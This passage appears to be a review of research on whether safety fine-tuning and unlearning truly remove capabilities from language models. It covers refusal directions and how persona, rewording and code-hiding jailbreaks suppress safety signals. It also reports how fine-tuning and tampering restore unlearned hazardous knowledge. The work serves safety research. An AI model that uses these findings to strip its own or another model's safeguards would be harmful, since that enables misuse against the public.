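| Supervised, medium | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| DPO, small | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
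| DPO, medium | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Unlearning, small | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Unlearning, medium | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |

Attack success against DPO at the medium learning rate ranged from 31.5% for mixed operations to 97.2% for mixed objects. Raising the rate helped against mixed operations, but with DPO and unlearning it made the other two attacks slightly more successful.

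The same DPO model gave nulls for 99.6% of plain unsafe requests, so it can't also have carried out 11.8% of them if both figures describe the same outputs. The researchers may have supplied the correct earlier symbols when they scored compliance, which would make it easier for the model to continue the answer. If so, the attack figures may overstate how often the model would comply unaided, and the 11.8% for plain requests is the right baseline for them.

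Jain and colleagues then repeated their measurements on successful attacks. These produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. The stronger the attack, the smaller the gap between attacked and safe inputs. Sensitivity also moved towards the level for safe inputs, though the two distributions did not fully overlap. They concluded that the update does not generalise to jailbreaks, so the model processes them as if they were safe.

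This conclusion has a selection problem. A successful attack makes the model answer as it would answer a safe request, so activations just before the answer are likely to look safe whatever the cause. Failed attacks of the same kind would provide a better test, because ΔW should act on them more strongly if the explanation is right. The experiments with learned vectors help a little, since attacked inputs moved closer to safe ones as the researchers increased the number of vectors from one to ten.

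The Llama evidence is weaker still. No official Llama-2 model had instruction tuning without safety tuning, so the researchers had to compare the pretrained model with the chat version, and any difference could come from either kind of training. The Llama experiments also compare only plain safe and unsafe requests, so the explanation of jailbreaks rests on the artificial model.

### One refusal direction or several

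Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provided stronger causal evidence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they found a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

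This agrees well with an unsafe cluster stretched along one direction. Because it involves only the finished chat model, it avoids the problem with the Llama comparison but can't show what safety fine-tuning changed.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed that question more directly in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear map from its activations before this training to those after. With supervised fine-tuning, a single direction could describe the change in each of the first ten layers, though later layers needed more. One dominant direction predicted refusal, which supports Jain's picture of a small, structured change. The starting model already followed instructions, so the comparison left out the effects of instruction tuning, but the model had also already had some safety training.

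However, Pan and colleagues found smaller directions tied to features such as role play and hypothetical stories, and some of these directions promoted the dominant one. Removing the words that triggered these features made the model refuse less often. A jailbreak might therefore work by avoiding particular cues, without making the whole request look safe.

Other studies have also found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions in which each direction, and any positive combination of them, controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between their directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off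 between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, so a single direction can summarise the behaviour well even if the mechanism has several parts.

### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

If ΔW specialises in unsafe inputs, safety might occupy its own set of directions in a model's weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one.

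They took the main directions of the update that turned each pretrained model into an aligned one, then trained the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers. Both kinds of training moved the weights along those directions to about the same extent, whereas harmful training should have moved them further if the directions were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of each new update along those directions preserved more of the maths gain than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harmfulness. They got similar results with models they had trained specifically for safety, including one trained only with DPO.

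This conflicts with a simple extension of Jain's result to large models, but it does not refute the result. Jain and colleagues asked which inputs the safety update acts on, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether later training moves the weights in the same directions as that update. An update could act mainly on unsafe inputs and still share its output directions with other kinds of learning.

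The findings on activations also conflict less than they seem to. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with those for maths prompts. But τ measures distance to the groups' averages, and two groups can have different averages even when their activations vary along the same directions.

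*AsFT* (2025) offers weak evidence for a special safety structure. In Llama-2-7B, harmful training moved the weights almost at right angles to the alignment update, but two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

### Whether jailbroken requests really look safe

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a more direct challenge in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They used a measure similar to τ to compare activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Harmful requests clustered together at the end of the instruction even when the model went on to answer them, whereas at the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse.

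Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later clusters could simply mean that the model had misjudged the requests it answered wrongly. To test this, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, phrased so that the model would say "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. They then pushed the activations for harmless requests along each direction and found that the two directions do different things. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

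Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. This fits Jain's measurements, which began where the model starts its answer, but it doesn't fit the conclusion that the model processes a jailbreak as if it were safe. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

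Different jailbreaks also seem to work in different ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts reduce activation along the refusal direction, which fits Jain's account. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, but the types that lowered it most were not the most successful. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reported that probes trained to predict whether some types of attack would succeed did poorly on types they had not seen, which is evidence against a single shared mechanism.

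Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds of successful attack, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found a different pattern for each before the model began to answer:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to adopt a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

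Only the code-based attacks clustered with harmless prompts, as Jain's explanation predicts. The rewording attacks are the hardest to explain, since the model complied even though its refusal signal was present. Either the signal was too late or too weak to stop the answer, or this direction does not fully capture what makes a model refuse.

Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attacks. Chua and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that strengthens both signals together on harmful requests, before and during the answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut the average success rate of four attacks to about a fifth of its original level. It also trained the model directly to write refusals, so linking the two signals may not account for all of the improvement.

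## Whether large language models keep capabilities that fine-tuning seems to remove

Most of the models in Jain's two studies had a few million weights and learned artificial tasks. If fine-tuning also leaves the capabilities of large language models in place, harmless further training should sometimes undo safety training, and knowledge that developers tried to delete should return after brief retraining. Permanently removing a capability should require something other than ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers have tested all three predictions on models with billions of weights, though mostly by observing the models' behaviour rather than examining their internals.

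### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the best-known evidence, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in October 2023, a month before the ICLR study. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of replies with the worst score, before and after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

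| Model | Alpaca, before | Alpaca, after | Dolly, before | Dolly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses far more, from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and, in only five gradient steps, from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. Ten examples can't teach a model how to carry out harmful requests in 11 categories, so the models must already have had most of the necessary capabilities, and safety training had only stopped them from using them.

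The results on harmless data are harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, but did not test which explanation was right. Adding refusals to the data helped only partly. With 250 safety examples added to Alpaca, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the starting rate.

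The problem has since appeared in models that take sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%, the worst result across three models and four datasets. The researchers had selected the audio, which matters because harmless examples can resemble harmful ones inside the model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who deliberately chose such examples and found that training on them weakened safety. A developer who picks data for other reasons may see a smaller loss of safety.

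In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with refusal training, including some of the most jailbreak-resistant open models then available. All eight were still vulnerable to tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations instead of its prompt.

### Telling recovered knowledge from new knowledge

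Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as facts useful for building weapons. Retraining the model on the deleted facts is a flawed way to check whether any of that knowledge remained, because the model can learn the facts again from the retraining. *BLADE* (2026), for example, retrained models for one pass on the data they were supposed to forget. Both of the unlearning methods it compared did worse afterward, but that could have happened even if they had removed all the targeted knowledge.

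Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

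The retraining can't teach the answers to the test questions, so if the model gets them right, it must have kept the knowledge. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented birthdays. After the retraining, a model that had never seen these birthdays answered at most 31.2% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining, so the test detected what was close to a deliberately built wrapper.

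For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the test recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with all three unlearning methods. This ratio includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would still mean that about 79% of its accuracy above chance had returned.

The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse, and cite Jain's ICLR study for the idea. The result fits the wrapper account well, but it comes from one dataset, and the third method left the birthdays largely recoverable.

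Failing to recover the facts with this test doesn't prove that they are gone, because a model could hide each one in a different place. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't be used on skills such as coding, or on the counting task at the centre of the ICLR study.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Unlearning cut accuracy from 70% to between 24% and 32%. After the strongest tampering attack, accuracy recovered to between 57% and 71% in seven of the eight models. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

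The exception was a method called TAR, which reached only 36% after the attacks. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 on a fluency test where the original model scored 0.78.

Che and colleagues did not separate independent facts as Deeb and Roger did, so some of the recovery might come from better test-taking. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. But that strategy can't explain scores of 57% and above, and a model has little time to learn biology in 16 steps.

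Two papers from 2026 also found that models can recover capabilities that unlearning seemed to remove. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, 200 steps of retraining restored nearly all performance on WMDP-Bio. For the older methods it tested, even training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, restored the original scores. The paper's new method resisted WikiText better but failed when the attacker trained on related documents. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless data could revive deleted content, even when the data shared no examples with that content.

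Some unlearning methods resist retraining better than others. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports accuracy below 40% after five passes of retraining, compared with about 50% for most rival methods and 35% for guessing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test and found that its method reduced recovery, even compared with models that had seemed to forget equally well before the attack. Such results need to be tested with strong attacks, because Deeb and Roger recovered knowledge from a model built to resist fine-tuning when they tried many learning rates and training lengths.

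So most unlearning methods leave a great deal of knowledge in large models. The experiments don't show how these methods suppress it. A small, localised wrapper is one possibility, but a diffuse change across many layers could also be easy to reverse.

### Same outputs, different starting weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two matched almost perfectly on both Korean and English text. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs.

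Lee and colleagues then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only one. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

This is strong evidence that outputs alone can't show whether a capability is gone, because the two copies behaved alike and differed only in their starting weights. But the language models had 100 million weights, about as many as the story models in the ICLR study, so the experiment gives little evidence about larger models.

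It also suggests a remedy, which is to apply unlearning first and then distil the result, meaning that a fresh network learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Doing so made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in a model that had never seen the data. Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

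(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the scale of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 only noise remains. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

On Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model, the results were less clear. The method slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining did.

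### Models that never learned the material

Developers can also keep the knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Robert Kirk, a co-first author of the ICLR study, also co-wrote this paper, which opens with a quotation from that study's abstract.

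The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on WikiText did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material.

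| Method | Study | Weights in the model | Retraining steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Che and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 16 | Most knowledge returned with seven of eight methods |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Lee and colleagues | 100 million | 500 | Relearning much slower, sometimes close to that of a filtered model |
| Filtering the pretraining data | O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 | Substantial resistance throughout |

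Even the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues think the cost of good training data would hinder an attacker more. Filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. No defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

Filtering worked for biology, but filtering out toxic text has not consistently made models harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, developers can use filtering to limit what a model knows but will still need safety fine-tuning to make it refuse such requests.

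Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and the document-filtered model's loss with about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

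Another approach, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), lets the model learn the unwanted material during pretraining but restricts which weights that material can update, so that developers can remove those weights afterwards. This separates the unwanted knowledge from the rest, which ordinary training doesn't seem to do. According to *DETER* (2026), which studies a related way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, the earlier paper's method holds up against adversarial fine-tuning.

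### A problem with measuring relearning speed

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged the filtering result. Rescaling some of a model's weights can change how fast it trains without changing any of its outputs. They rescaled O'Brien's filtered model this way and then trained it on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates. The table shows accuracy afterwards, in per cent.

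| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once this effect is taken into account. The results on other questions support a weaker conclusion. Rescaling reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0, and with three runs per model it is uncertain how much of the remaining gap is real. The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien's.

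How fast a model relearns something depends partly on how its weights are scaled. This also affects reverse fine-tuning, which uses quick revival as a sign that a capability survived. Deeb and Roger's test is less affected because it measures whether facts return without being taught again, not how quickly they return.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The wrapper claim is weakest where later training teaches something new, such as Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, which no pretraining data could have contained. For skills, the main dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training has a model attempt problems, usually in mathematics or programming, and reinforces the attempts that an automatic check marks as correct.

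*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation from another model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training problems follow a curriculum, or planned sequence.

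The sequence could matter when a solution needs several steps. Suppose it needs three, and the original model takes each with a probability of 1%. The model will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce. Training first on easier problems that need only one of the steps could make each step common, and the model would then find the full solution often enough for training to reinforce it.

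Much also depends on what counts as having an ability. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p = 0.001, it almost always fails on a single attempt but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Judged over 1,000 attempts, it already had the ability, and training only made it reliable. For users, though, that reliability may be all that determines whether the model can do a task.

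The ICLR study's definition is stricter than either, since the correct answer must be readable on every input the capability covers. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would probably not qualify, so training that made it reliable could count as creating a capability. Evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do therefore supports the wrapper claim less than it seems to. According to the 2025 paper, the methods of the time also fell far short of using the original model's full potential, so its results don't set a limit on what longer or better training can do.

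### Reception

Jain and colleagues cited two contemporary studies, by Kotha and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, as support from other experimental setups for their view that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's capabilities. Later researchers have cited the ICLR study mainly to explain why safeguards added after pretraining are easy to undo. Rathi and Radford, for instance, cite it among the evidence that models are not organised in a way that lets developers cut out a capability afterwards. Some of these citations are not independent, since Kirk is an author of both the ICLR study and the tampering study by Che and colleagues.

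According to Jain's CV, reverse fine-tuning "has become the staple method for evaluating unlearning". Retraining is a standard test, and Lee and colleagues describe resistance to it as the main criterion in recent work. But the idea is older than the ICLR study. Deeb and Roger trace the use of relearning time to two papers that Golatkar and colleagues published in 2020.

Jain's CV lists a spotlight for the NeurIPS study at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Jain says that Gemma Scope, a set of tools for inspecting Google's Gemma models, also drew on the study's insights to highlight the value of such tools for safety. Jain also says that later work used the ICLR study to argue against relying on safety fine-tuning to assure safety. The CV links to a February 2024 comment that Wichita State University and others sent to NIST, the US standards agency.
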